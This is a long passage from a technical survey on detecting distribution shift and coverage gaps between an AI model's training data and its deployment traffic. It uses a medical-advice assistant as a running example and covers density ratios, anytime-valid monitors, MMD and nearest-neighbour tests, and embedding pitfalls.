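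*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) relates the ESS to the average squared density ratio, the measure of poor overlap that Clivio and colleagues use. As the sample grows, the ESS as a fraction of the training set approaches 1 divided by that average. In the example, the average is 5.6, which corresponds to the ESS of 1,779. The paper also restates a known bound on how far the error in deployment can exceed the weighted training error. The bound widens in proportion to 1/√(ESS fraction), so for group B it is about four times as wide as it would be without a shift. Dropping features never makes measured overlap worse, so a developer can improve the ESS just by deleting a column. In the example, the ESS would be 10,000 if urgency were the only feature. ESS values are therefore comparable only if they come from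 the same features.

A more serious defect of the ESS is that it can rise when coverage gets worse. Suppose the developers deleted the 50 urgent, colloquial prompts from the training set. Group B's coverage would get worse, but its ESS would rise from 575 to about 3,060, because the formula uses only the weights of training examples and none of the remaining examples has an extreme weight. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) makes the general point that neither the ESS nor alternatives such as the inverse of the largest weight use the samples' locations. One safeguard is to check the average weight, which should be 1. After the deletion, it would be only 0.72 for group B, because 28% of the group's traffic would have no counterpart in the training set.

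In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) reused one language-model system's logged answers to predict how other systems would score on 4,961 prompts. The raw weights gave an effective sample size (ESS) below 1% of the sample. Stabilising the weights raised it above 80%, but the predictions still ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. For systems that differed meaningfully from the logged one, only 19–49% of the logged answers lay in the region that contained 90% of the other system's answers. Stabilising made the weights more even but added no answers to that region.

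A second statistic, the share of a group's traffic whose density ratio exceeds a limit, avoids this defect because it counts deployment messages instead of training examples. With a limit of 10, the share is 15% for all traffic, 0% for group A and 28% for group B. Messages of a kind absent from the training set still count, because their ratio is infinite. The share is also easy to act on, since the developer can read the messages that exceed the limit.

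The limit is a judgement call. At a limit of 3, group B's share would jump to 58%, because its routine, colloquial messages have a ratio of 5. The limit should also depend on the size of the training set, because a ratio compares proportions, not numbers of examples. A million training prompts in the same proportions would include 5,000 urgent, colloquial examples to learn from, even though group B's ratio would still be 56.

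A density ratio computed on pooled traffic can hide poor coverage of a small group. If group B sent only 1% of all messages, the pooled ratio for urgent, colloquial prompts would be about 4.5. A monitor using that ratio would flag no messages, although group B's own ratio would still be 56.

### Choosing a threshold

These statistics fluctuate from week to week even if nothing has changed, so an alarm needs a threshold that normal variation rarely crosses. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a typical procedure for models that flag harmful prompts. The monitor compares a stored *reference window* of the classifier's early scores with a *moving window* of the latest 100 or 200 scores. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. To set the threshold, Leong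 ran 50 streams without a shift through the whole system, recorded the highest value of the statistic in each and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

The same method works for the share of group B's traffic above the limit. The developer takes messages from a period when the assistant worked well, draws many artificial streams from them, calculates the share in every window and records each stream's maximum. The simulation has to include every step that adds noise, such as retraining the classifier. Using more than 50 streams is advisable, because the 97th percentile of 50 maximums depends on the two or three highest.

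The reference window must stay fixed. If it absorbed new messages, slow drift would become part of the reference. The density ratio should still compare deployment with the training set, since a gap that existed on launch day will not show up as a change from the first weeks of use.

Taking the maximum over a whole stream corrects for repeated looks, but only for monitoring periods as long as the simulated streams. Suppose a team tests one group every week without any correction, and each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. With ten groups, the team should expect 26 false alarms a year.

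The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year at 5%, each of the 520 tests would need a significance level of about 0.01%. The Šidák correction is slightly less strict, but Leong points out that it requires independent statistics. Independence is doubtful for groups of patients who live through the same flu season. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) explains that thresholds must keep getting stricter as the number of looks grows, so neither correction suits a monitor with no planned end.

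### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

Statisticians have found a way around this by treating the test as a series of bets. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new input before it arrives. The wealth after input t is

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × bₜ(Xₜ),

where the payoff bₜ must average at most 1 if there has been no shift. The gambler then can't expect to make money unless something has changed, so growing wealth is evidence of a shift. *Ville's inequality* limits how often luck alone can make the gambler rich:

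P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α if there is no shift.

For α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. The chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the team checks the wealth after every message and runs the monitor for years, stopping whenever it likes.

Suppose 10% of group B's messages were urgent and colloquial in the reference period, and the gambler bets that the share has risen to 28%. Each such message multiplies the wealth by 0.28/0.10 = 2.8, and every other message multiplies it by 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. Without a shift, the average payoff is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the share is 28%, the wealth grows by about 14% per message in the long run and reaches 20 after roughly 25 messages. If the share has risen only to 15%, even a gambler who bets on exactly that figure needs about 250 messages.

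The example assumes that the developer knows the reference share exactly. If the share were actually 13%, the average payoff without a shift would be 1.06, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Older methods avoid relying on a fixed estimate by adding each new input to the reference data, but then inputs that arrive after a shift soon make later ones look normal. Liu and colleagues keep the reference set fixed and build on a method that slightly reduces the payoff of every bet, in proportion to the uncertainty about the reference distribution.

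Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, dispense with the tax. Their method reduces each input to a single score. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps, and without a shift, the first new score is equally likely to land in any of them. If earlier scores have landed in a gap, it is probably a wide one, so the next score is more likely to land there too. The exact probability that score t falls in gap j is

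(1 + number of earlier new scores in gap j) / (n + t),

and the gambler bets against these probabilities. The guarantee is an average over possible reference sets, whereas the tax method's guarantee holds for any particular reference set that isn't unusually unrepresentative.

The tax delays the alarm if the shift comes late, because the gambler slowly loses money during the quiet period and has to win it back. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the initial wealth among many gamblers, one starting at each input, so that the one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. They tested this with 1,000 reference images and a stream of 8,000 clean photographs followed by corrupted ones. The typical delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier version. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the quiet period's length, which they proved is unavoidable for any method with this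 kind of guarantee.

Classical methods such as CUSUM, which dates from 1954, avoid this problem by offering a weaker guarantee. They control the *average run length*, the average time until a false alarm, but a false alarm will eventually occur. This may be the better choice for a team that can investigate one false alarm every few years.

Both betting methods assume that, without a shift, inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Messages to a medical assistant probably violate this assumption, because those sent on Monday mornings differ from those sent on Saturday nights. The choice of score also affects which shifts the methods detect. Kuang and Xia showed that tests sensitive to scores moving up or down almost never detected changes that only made the scores more spread out. A second test aimed at spread detected nearly all such changes, and splitting the initial wealth between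 the two tests covered both cases with little loss in performance.

### Many groups and small groups

A team that monitors ten groups runs ten such tests at once. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows how to adjust the threshold. The strict rule multiplies it by the number of groups, so the wealth must reach 10/0.05 = 200 instead of 20. This keeps the expected number of false alarms at or below 0.05. A more lenient rule controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged groups that have not changed. It flags r groups if each has a wealth of at least 200/r. For example, it would flag four groups with a wealth of 50 each, although the strict rule would flag none of them.

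The lenient rule does not work with classical detectors that guarantee only an average run length. Even if no group has changed, such a detector will eventually raise an alarm, and every group it flags then is a false discovery. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore use betting processes to control the false discovery rate whenever a team chooses to stop. However, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that procedures that control this rate can be slow to detect late changes, because the threshold has become high by then.

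Detection time depends less on the number of groups than on the size of the shift. In a simple model with normally distributed data, Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that the number of observations sufficient to detect a shift grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and the inverse square of the shift's size. In the betting example, raising the threshold from 20 to 200 increases the wait from about 25 messages to about 40 for the large shift, and from 250 to about 430 for the small one.

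The main drawback of splitting traffic into finer groups is that each group sends fewer messages. If group B sends ten a week, collecting 25 messages takes two and a half weeks, and collecting 430 takes 43 weeks. The estimates are also noisy. With only 20 messages in the moving window, group B's ratio of 56 could easily come out at 35 or 75. A longer window reduces the noise but delays the alarm, and merging small groups can hide a problem in one of them.

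A small reference sample is harder to make up for. Kuang and Xia proved that if the reference sample has a fixed size, no test that must work for every possible distribution can guarantee detection, even with endless monitoring. Monitoring forever would reveal the new distribution exactly, but the developer would still know the old one only from the reference sample. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and shift by half a standard deviation. With 20 reference scores and α = 5%, a test that works for every distribution can detect the shift at most about 72% of the time. With 50 reference scores, it can detect the shift at most 97% of the time.

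In practice, a small reference sample hurts some methods more than others. Kuang and Xia tested methods on severe corruptions of small photographs and counted how many images each one needed to detect 80% of the corruptions.

| Reference images | Kuang and Xia's test | Test with a growing reference set | Test with a taxed bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
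| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

These corruptions were severe, and a gradual change in how patients write would be harder to detect. The taxed bet worked well with 1,000 reference images but failed with 20, so a method that works for the overall traffic may be useless for a minority group with few reference examples.

Statistical significance should not be the only condition for an alarm. In a large group, a monitor will eventually detect differences too small to matter, and staff who receive many such alarms learn to ignore them. To prevent this, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, ask an expert to set a minimum subgroup size and a minimum drop in performance before testing. Their test only has to show that some subgroup exceeds both minimums, which takes less data than identifying the whole subgroup but does require labels.

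Labels are also what a team needs to find out whether a shift does any harm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep the number small by letting another model label most of the inputs and using a few true labels to correct its bias. The monitor raises an alarm when

lower bound on the average error rate since launch > upper bound on the original error rate + tolerance.

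The false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how bad the other model's labels are, but an average since launch reacts slowly to late changes. If the error rate jumped from 5% to 15% after 50 weeks, the average would take more than 12 weeks to rise by two percentage points, even if every label were available. An alarm on the density ratio could come much earlier, and the team could use it to decide which messages to label first.

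### When the two samples are too far apart

All of this depends on a usable estimate of the density ratio, and estimates fail when training and deployment inputs differ too much. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this the *density-chasm problem*. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average logarithm of the density ratio over deployment inputs, in *nats* if the logarithm is natural. In their experiments, the classifier method typically worked up to about 20 nats and was often severely inaccurate beyond that.

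The example is far from this limit, at 0.5 nats for all traffic and 1.3 for group B, but it has only two features. The divergence is 8 nats in the earlier example of 400 independent features whose means each differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, and it would be 20 with a thousand such features. Many text embeddings have several hundred dimensions or more, so a divergence of this size is possible even if no single dimension looks unusual.

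The failure arises because the samples become too easy to tell apart. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions of equal width, centred at m and −m. Estimating how fast the ratio changes requires examples from the middle, where the samples mix. When the distributions are 20 nats apart, only about one example in 1,300 lies on the wrong side of the midpoint, and at 50 nats about one in 3.5 million. Without any such examples, a steeper classifier always fits better, so training pushes its slope, and with it the estimated ratio, towards infinity. The sample size needed to prevent this grows exponentially with m². Likewise, in an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, an exponential increase in data reduced the error only linearly.

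Developers often *clip* the ratios, which means setting a floor and a ceiling for them, and this can hide the failure. If the classifier separates the samples perfectly, every training example ends up at the floor, as Leong observed with the embeddings of several safety classifiers. All weights are then equal and the ESS is 100%, the best possible value. An AUC close to 1 together with such an ESS is a sign that the estimate has collapsed.

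Clipping can make coverage look better than it is, even when the ratios are estimated well. Capping them at 10 would raise group B's ESS from 575 to about 2,700 without adding any examples. Urgent, colloquial messages would then make up only 6.5% of the reweighted training set, compared with 28% of group B's traffic. Clipping can still help when training a model, because it keeps a few examples from dominating, but a monitor should use the raw ratios. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* accordingly reports its diagnostics uncapped.

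A smoother alternative is the relative density ratio, which divides the deployment density by the average of the deployment and training densities and so never exceeds 2. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) found that it worked much better when the distributions barely overlap. However, it makes large ratios hard for a monitor to distinguish. In the example, ratios of 30 and 56 become 1.94 and 1.96.

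Rhodes and colleagues proposed a remedy called *telescoping*. It creates a series of intermediate datasets by gradually blending examples from one sample with examples from the other. Neighbouring datasets are hard to tell apart, so a classifier can estimate the ratio between them, and multiplying these ratios gives the ratio between the two ends:

p₀/pₘ = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (pₘ₋₁/pₘ).

*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023), co-written by all three inventors of telescoping, identified a flaw in the method. Each classifier in the chain learns from two neighbouring datasets, but the developer applies it to the original inputs, which may look quite different. In a one-dimensional test, every classifier was accurate on its own data and inaccurate on the original inputs. The paper replaced the chain with a single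 classifier that sorts examples into the two original samples and one or more auxiliary samples that overlap with both. The logarithm of the density ratio is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two original classes. This approach often beat telescoping in the paper's experiments.

Choi and colleagues tried to bring the samples closer together with an invertible transformation of the data, which leaves the density ratio unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues objected that an invertible transformation also leaves the divergence unchanged, and the method did not work well on their problems. Compressing the features reduces the divergence but can discard information about the correct answer. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) belongs to a line of work that looks for a few informative directions in the data instead of using all dimensions at once.

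Newer estimators extend telescoping to a continuous path between the two distributions and add up the changes in the log-ratio along it. Until recently this required slow numerical integration. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* instead trains a network to estimate the total change over whole intervals, and matched the accuracy of the best existing methods with far fewer evaluations of the network. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates the whole path in a single step. Much of the theory assumes that the ratio has an upper limit or is already known, but *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) drops both assumptions.

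A better estimate of a very large ratio may not help a developer much, though. For two normal distributions of the same shape with a divergence of only 2.3 nats, reweighting 10,000 training examples leaves an effective sample size (ESS) of 100, even if the ratio is known exactly. Reweighting therefore stops being useful long before the classifier method breaks down at around 20 nats. Developers don't need an exact ratio to set an alarm either, because their next step is the same whether a message is a thousand or a million times as common as it was in training.

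## Testing coverage in learned embeddings

A developer can also look for gaps without estimating a density ratio, by checking where new messages land among the embeddings of the training messages. Some tests check one message at a time, while others compare whole sets. One related method counts labelled kinds of message, and another measures the directions in which the training data varies. Most of these tests are simple to run, and the harder problem is that an embedding may leave out the features that determine the right answer or include irrelevant ones.

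### Distance to the nearest training messages

The most direct test measures how far a new message is from its closest neighbours in the training set. A common measure of distance between two embeddings a and b is the cosine distance,

1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 0 if they point in the same direction. The developer can average it over the k nearest training messages, with k = 5, for instance. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) scores software code by its nearest neighbours because different types of security flaw form separate clusters.

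A distance of 0.3 means little by itself. To interpret it, the developer sets aside n training messages, measures how far each is from the remaining ones, and ranks the new message among them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the formula, which for distances becomes

p = (1 + number of held-out messages at least as far away as the new one) / (n + 1).

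The held-out messages have to be removed from the reference set, because otherwise each would be its own nearest neighbour at a distance of zero. Suppose the developers of the medical-advice assistant hold out 1,000 of their 10,000 training messages, and four of them are at least as far from the other 9,000 as a new message is. The new message's p-value is then 5/1,001, or about 0.5%. A message from the same source as the training data would have at most a 0.5% chance of a p-value that low.

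That guarantee is an average over all the held-out sets the team might have drawn. A team with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. The problem grows when a team combines many p-values, since they all depend on the same held-out messages. Bates and colleagues proved that Fisher's method, a standard test of whether a batch contains anything unusual, fails for this reason. With three times as many new messages as held-out ones, its false alarm rate approaches 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which flags individual messages and limits the false discovery rate, remains valid on average. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that hold for most individual held-out sets but are less sensitive.

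Nearest-neighbour distance works well for finding places with no data but poorly for measuring a shortage. If messages vary freely in d directions around a point, the distance to the k-th neighbour depends only on the d-th root of the local density. The assistant's training set has 79 times as many urgent, formal messages as urgent, colloquial ones. If both kinds are equally varied and d = 20, the colloquial ones will lie only about 24% further from their neighbours. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a similar pattern in practice, in which distance methods easily detect inputs very unlike the training data but do worse on those that resemble it.

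A score for one message also doesn't measure how often such messages arrive. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) is about attempts to copy a language model by sending it many queries. Each query looks plausible, and the attack appears only as a weak shift over a whole window of traffic. Similarly, each colloquial message to the assistant might look ordinary even if such messages have become several times as common.

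### Maximum mean discrepancy

To detect such shifts, a developer can compare two sets of embeddings as wholes. The best-known statistic is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It needs a measure of similarity κ, usually

κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, set σ to the median distance between points in the two samples combined. The squared discrepancy is then

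MMD² = (average κ within the training sample) + (average κ within the deployment sample) − 2 × (average κ between the samples).

If both samples come from the same distribution, messages are as similar to those in the other sample as to those in their own, and MMD² is close to zero. To find out how large MMD² could be by chance, the developer pools the samples, splits them at random many times and recalculates it for each split. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits with an MMD² at least as high as that of the original samples.

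MMD misses more shifts when only a small part of the traffic changes. Rabanser and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, and compressed every image to 32 numbers before testing. With 1,000 new images, MMD detected 78% of the shifts that affected every image, but only 44% of those that affected one image in ten. It also did badly on raw pixels. Testing each of the 32 numbers separately, with a strict correction for multiple tests, worked about as well as testing them together with MMD, which surprised the researchers.

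A more basic limitation is that MMD is symmetric, so it counts a surplus of training data as much as a shortage, although only a shortage reduces coverage. Suppose κ is 1 for two messages of the same kind and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between each kind's share of training and its share of deployment, which is 0.081 for the assistant. Urgent, colloquial messages contribute 0.021 (0.5% of training against 15% of deployment). Urgent, formal messages contribute just as much (39.5% against 25%), although the training set has more than enough of them. If the training set and the deployment traffic were swapped, MMD² would still be 0.081, but no kind of message would be more than 1.6 times as common in deployment as in training.

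*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which MMD is smaller for a problem where much of the deployment distribution lies outside the training data than for one where the training data covers all of it. The paper proposes a one-sided measure. It takes the regions where the training density is below a fixed level ε and no higher than the deployment density, then subtracts the share of training data in them from the share of deployment data. The measure is 0 for the covered problem and 0.33 for the other. For the assistant, with ε = 1%, it would be 1.5% for group A and 27.5% for group B. Unlike MMD, it requires estimating the densities.

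Nearest neighbours can also provide a one-sided test of whole samples. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, count the points in a reference sample whose nearest neighbour in the combined data also belongs to the reference sample. They designed the test to compare a language model's internal states on a prompt with those on its response, which can be much longer or shorter than the prompt. A coverage monitor could treat the deployment messages as the reference sample. An unusually high count would mean that new messages tend to lie closer to each other than to anything in the training set.

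Even a well-measured discrepancy may not indicate how much performance will suffer. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models. The researchers measured shifts with MAUVE, which divides the embedding space into cells and compares how much of each sample falls into each cell. A score of 1 means the samples match, and random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96. The researchers then trained three small language models on prompts from one source and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of an "oracle" model trained on data from the test source.

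| Shift between | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time periods | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Measured by MAUVE, user groups resembled each other slightly more than time periods did, yet the models lost about twice as often on an unfamiliar group as on an unfamiliar period. Part of this difference probably comes from the experimental design. For time, the oracle's training data came from all months up to the test month, including those the other model had learned from, while for user groups, the two models learned from different people. The comparison between user groups and regions doesn't have this problem, and there a much larger shift made almost no difference to how often the models lost. A MAUVE threshold that works for one type of shift may therefore be wrong for another.

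### Counting labelled combinations

Coverage can be tested without distances by counting the examples that have each combination of labelled attribute values. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* writes each combination as a *pattern*, with an X for "any value", and looks for maximal uncovered patterns. Fewer than τ examples match such a pattern, but at least τ match every more general one.

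With τ = 100, the assistant's training set has exactly one such pattern, (urgent, colloquial). It qualifies because only 50 messages match it, while 4,000 match (urgent, X) and 650 match (X, colloquial). A developer can understand this result and act on it, for example by collecting more urgent, colloquial messages.

The list can become unmanageably long, however. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 3ᵈ patterns, and in a worst case that the paper constructs, a table with 20 records and 20 attributes has 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns at a threshold of 11. An expert therefore has to choose a few attributes in advance and discard impossible combinations, such as teenagers with graduate degrees. The method cannot find gaps along attributes that the expert left out.

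Someone also has to label the attributes, and automatic labels can hide the gap the developer is looking for. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* tested a gender classifier from a well-known face-recognition package, and on one set of images only 8% of the people it labelled as women were women. For the assistant, even a much better classifier could hide the gap. If it wrongly marked one in ten of the 600 routine, colloquial messages as urgent, those 60 would be added to the real 50 and the pattern would pass the threshold of 100.

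Human labels are more reliable but expensive, particularly for rare groups. People can stop once they find τ examples of a group, but they may have to inspect almost the whole dataset to prove that the group is uncovered. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* reduces this cost by showing workers a set of images and asking whether anyone in it belongs to the group. If the answer is no, the algorithm drops the set. Otherwise, it splits the set and repeats the question.

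### A coverage score for linear models

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) developed a coverage score for a different purpose. Some behaviours of a language model correspond to a direction in its internal activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. For example, researchers can find a "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Armstrong and colleagues transferred such directions from one model to another using a linear map fitted to both models' activations on the same unlabelled prompts. The map can transfer a direction accurately only if the activations on those prompts vary along it.

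Let X be the matrix of the first model's activations on these prompts, with their average subtracted, and let δ be the direction. The score is

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX.

The penalty λ keeps the map from relying on directions in which the data hardly varies. If the squared deviations along one of the data's principal directions add up to s, then S multiplies that part of δ by s/(s + λ). The score is therefore close to 1 if the prompts vary a great deal along δ and 0 if they don't vary along it at all. It requires no labels from the second model. If the two models' activations are linearly related, up to random noise, the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the second model's own direction satisfies

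sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the direction.

Across more than 16,000 runs, the score had a rank correlation between 0.45 and 0.71 with how well the transferred directions worked. For refusal, directions scoring at least 0.95 reproduced an average of 99% of the effect of the second model's own direction, while those scoring below 0.8 reproduced only 4%.

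Data from the right source can still provide poor coverage. The general prompts included 600 questions from ARC, a multiple-choice test, but a direction that helps pick the correct answers to ARC questions achieved only 16% of its potential gain in accuracy after the transfer. The direction works on a question followed by a candidate answer, and the general prompts contained only questions. Adding unlabelled questions with candidate answers raised the figure to 88%. A reward model also reads a prompt together with a response, so a developer who checks only the prompts could miss the same kind of gap.

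The score's main weakness as a coverage test is that it assumes linearity. Suppose the assistant's embedding consisted of two numbers, one for urgency and one for tone, each either 0 or 1, and the developers deleted all 50 urgent, colloquial messages. With λ = 1, the score would still be above 0.99 in every direction, because the remaining messages vary in both urgency and tone. This high score would be reassuring if the effects of urgency and tone added up, since the other three kinds of message would then determine the effect of the fourth. But if slang changes how the assistant recognises urgency, the score misses the gap.

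### Why a plot is weak evidence

Many teams judge coverage by looking at a plot of the embeddings instead of running a test. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, and new messages that land among the training points seem to be covered. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) use this reasoning in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* for a model that corrects the confidence of language models. They consider coverage adequate if the points for unseen tasks fall within the training region of a UMAP plot. Their tests on eight held-out tasks are better evidence because they measured the calibration errors directly.

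Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that t-SNE plots do not reliably show how far apart groups are. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged, so for any dataset with clear clusters, another with almost no separation produces exactly the same plot. t-SNE also cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others. In one of their examples, a third of the data were outliers, but the plot placed them inside two tidy clusters. A plot could likewise place a new kind of message among the training data.

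These proofs apply to t-SNE, but other methods have a related problem. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) shows that in many cases no picture with a fixed number of dimensions can keep neighbours close and everything else far away. A plot can still suggest which messages to read, but the developer should measure distances in the original embedding.

### Embeddings that hide a gap

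Any distance-based test can fail if the embedding has discarded a causal feature. Johansson and colleagues studied a popular way to prepare a model for new conditions, which is to learn a representation in which training and deployment data look alike. They constructed a two-feature example in which this approach can fail completely.

The equivalent for the assistant is the earlier case in which every urgent training message is formal and every routine one colloquial, except that deployment reverses the pairing. In both periods, half the messages are urgent and half are colloquial, so an embedding that keeps only urgency has the same distribution in both, as does one that keeps only tone. MMD is therefore zero for both embeddings. If the right advice depends only on urgency, a model using the tone embedding makes no errors in training but gets every deployment message wrong. The developer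 cannot tell which embedding is the good one from the training labels and the unlabelled new messages.

The general argument starts from a well-known bound:

deployment error ≤ training error + distance between the two distributions + λ*,

where λ* is the lowest combined error on training and deployment data that any single classifier of the chosen type could achieve. (It has nothing to do with the penalty λ above.) Johansson and colleagues point out that moving to a representation can reduce the distance but can never reduce λ*, and may increase it. The developer can estimate the training error and the distance from the available data. Estimating λ* takes labels from deployment, so a developer without them sees the distance shrink and not the loss that may come with it.

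Discarding a feature can also turn covariate shift into conditional shift. Suppose the assistant's embedding keeps tone but not urgency. In the original training set, 50 of the 650 colloquial messages were urgent, or about 8%, compared with 43% in deployment. The right advice for each message has not changed, but the right advice for the embedding "colloquial" has, because a larger share of the messages it represents are now urgent. The density ratio for colloquial messages would be about 5, which would hide the ratio of 30 for the urgent ones.

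Embeddings taken from the monitored model itself are particularly prone to this, because training doesn't push a classifier to learn features its task doesn't require. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a distance test separated dogs from the training classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. An assistant trained on very few emergencies described in slang may similarly place them close to routine complaints in slang.

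### Embeddings that invent a gap

Keeping everything causes the opposite problem. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. Topic and writing level may affect both politeness and reply time, so the analyst wants to compare emails that are alike in these respects. The analyst might adjust for the full text, since nobody knows in advance which parts matter. But the full text also reveals whether the email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1, and overlap seems to fail completely.

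Gui and Veitch solve this by replacing the text X with two predictions,

η(X) = (expected reply time if polite, expected reply time if rude).

Two emails with the same η(X) can differ in tone, so there may be polite and rude examples to compare. η(X) is enough to identify the effect of tone that doesn't depend on other properties of the email if two conditions hold. The parts of the text that tone alone does not determine must include every common cause of tone and reply time, and overlap must hold for those parts. The analyst can estimate the probability that an email is polite given η(X) and check whether it stays away from 0 and 1. In experiments, the method had much less bias than a model that only predicted the outcome.

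If the assistant's app started adding a greeting to each message after launch, a classifier could use the greeting to recognise every deployment message, and the estimated density ratios would become extreme. The effect on distance tests is less obvious: irrelevant differences obscure relevant ones. Li and colleagues found that restricting a distance test to the most informative directions raised its AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions chosen for one type of unfamiliar image made the test worse on other types.

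Keeping only the features that predict the outcome is sensible, but it can hide the coverage gap again. Gui and Veitch note that their overlap check works only if the estimate of η(X) is good. That estimate comes from labelled data, so it is least reliable for kinds of text that are rare in the data. If the assistant's outcome model gives urgent messages written in slang similar predictions to routine complaints, those messages will appear well covered. Gui and Veitch partly guard against losing information by also training their network to predict politeness, which makes it less likely to drop features that affect both politeness and the outcome.

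### Choosing and checking an embedding

A developer can first test whether the embedding contains the features that experts expect to matter. For the assistant, clinicians could write pairs of colloquial messages that differ in urgency but hardly in wording. The developer would then train a linear classifier to recognise the urgent messages from their embeddings and test it on new pairs. Li and colleagues use a similar "oracle", trained on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, to approximate the best performance that any test on those features could achieve. If the oracle fails, a distance test that has never seen the unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to succeed. Larger models reduce the oracle's error only slowly. On a difficult set of images, the largest model they tested, trained on internet-scale data, still had an oracle error of more than 5%.

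Success on these pairs is not enough, because the embedding might encode urgency in a way that has little effect on distances. The developer should also write pairs with the same medical content in different tones and compare the distances within the two types of pair. If a change of tone moves a message much further than a change from routine to urgent, a nearest-neighbour test will mostly measure tone.

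General-purpose embeddings may include many irrelevant details, while embeddings from the monitored model may leave out relevant ones. According to *Trust The Typical* (2026), fine-tuning a model for a task can also damage the geometry that distance tests need. But when Rabanser and colleagues compared representations of images, the classifier's own output probabilities gave the best results overall. They acknowledge that some shifts leave those probabilities unchanged, so a second embedding may still be needed.

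Detecting unfamiliar text also depends on how a method combines the embeddings of the text's *tokens* (words or parts of words). Many methods average them, which can obscure a short but important phrase in a long message. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses token-level information instead. Even the best method for one task can be of little use on another: with the threshold set for 95% true positives, this approach cut the false positive rate from 27.8% to 4.7% on a news-summarisation task, but only from 77.1% to 70.4% on English–French translation.

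*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the same two-sample test can give different results in different representations, so it makes sense to run the test in at least two. If a general-purpose embedding shows a large shift and the assistant's own embedding shows none, either the shift is irrelevant or the assistant's embedding fails to capture something important. Reading the messages that moved most may show which of these is true.

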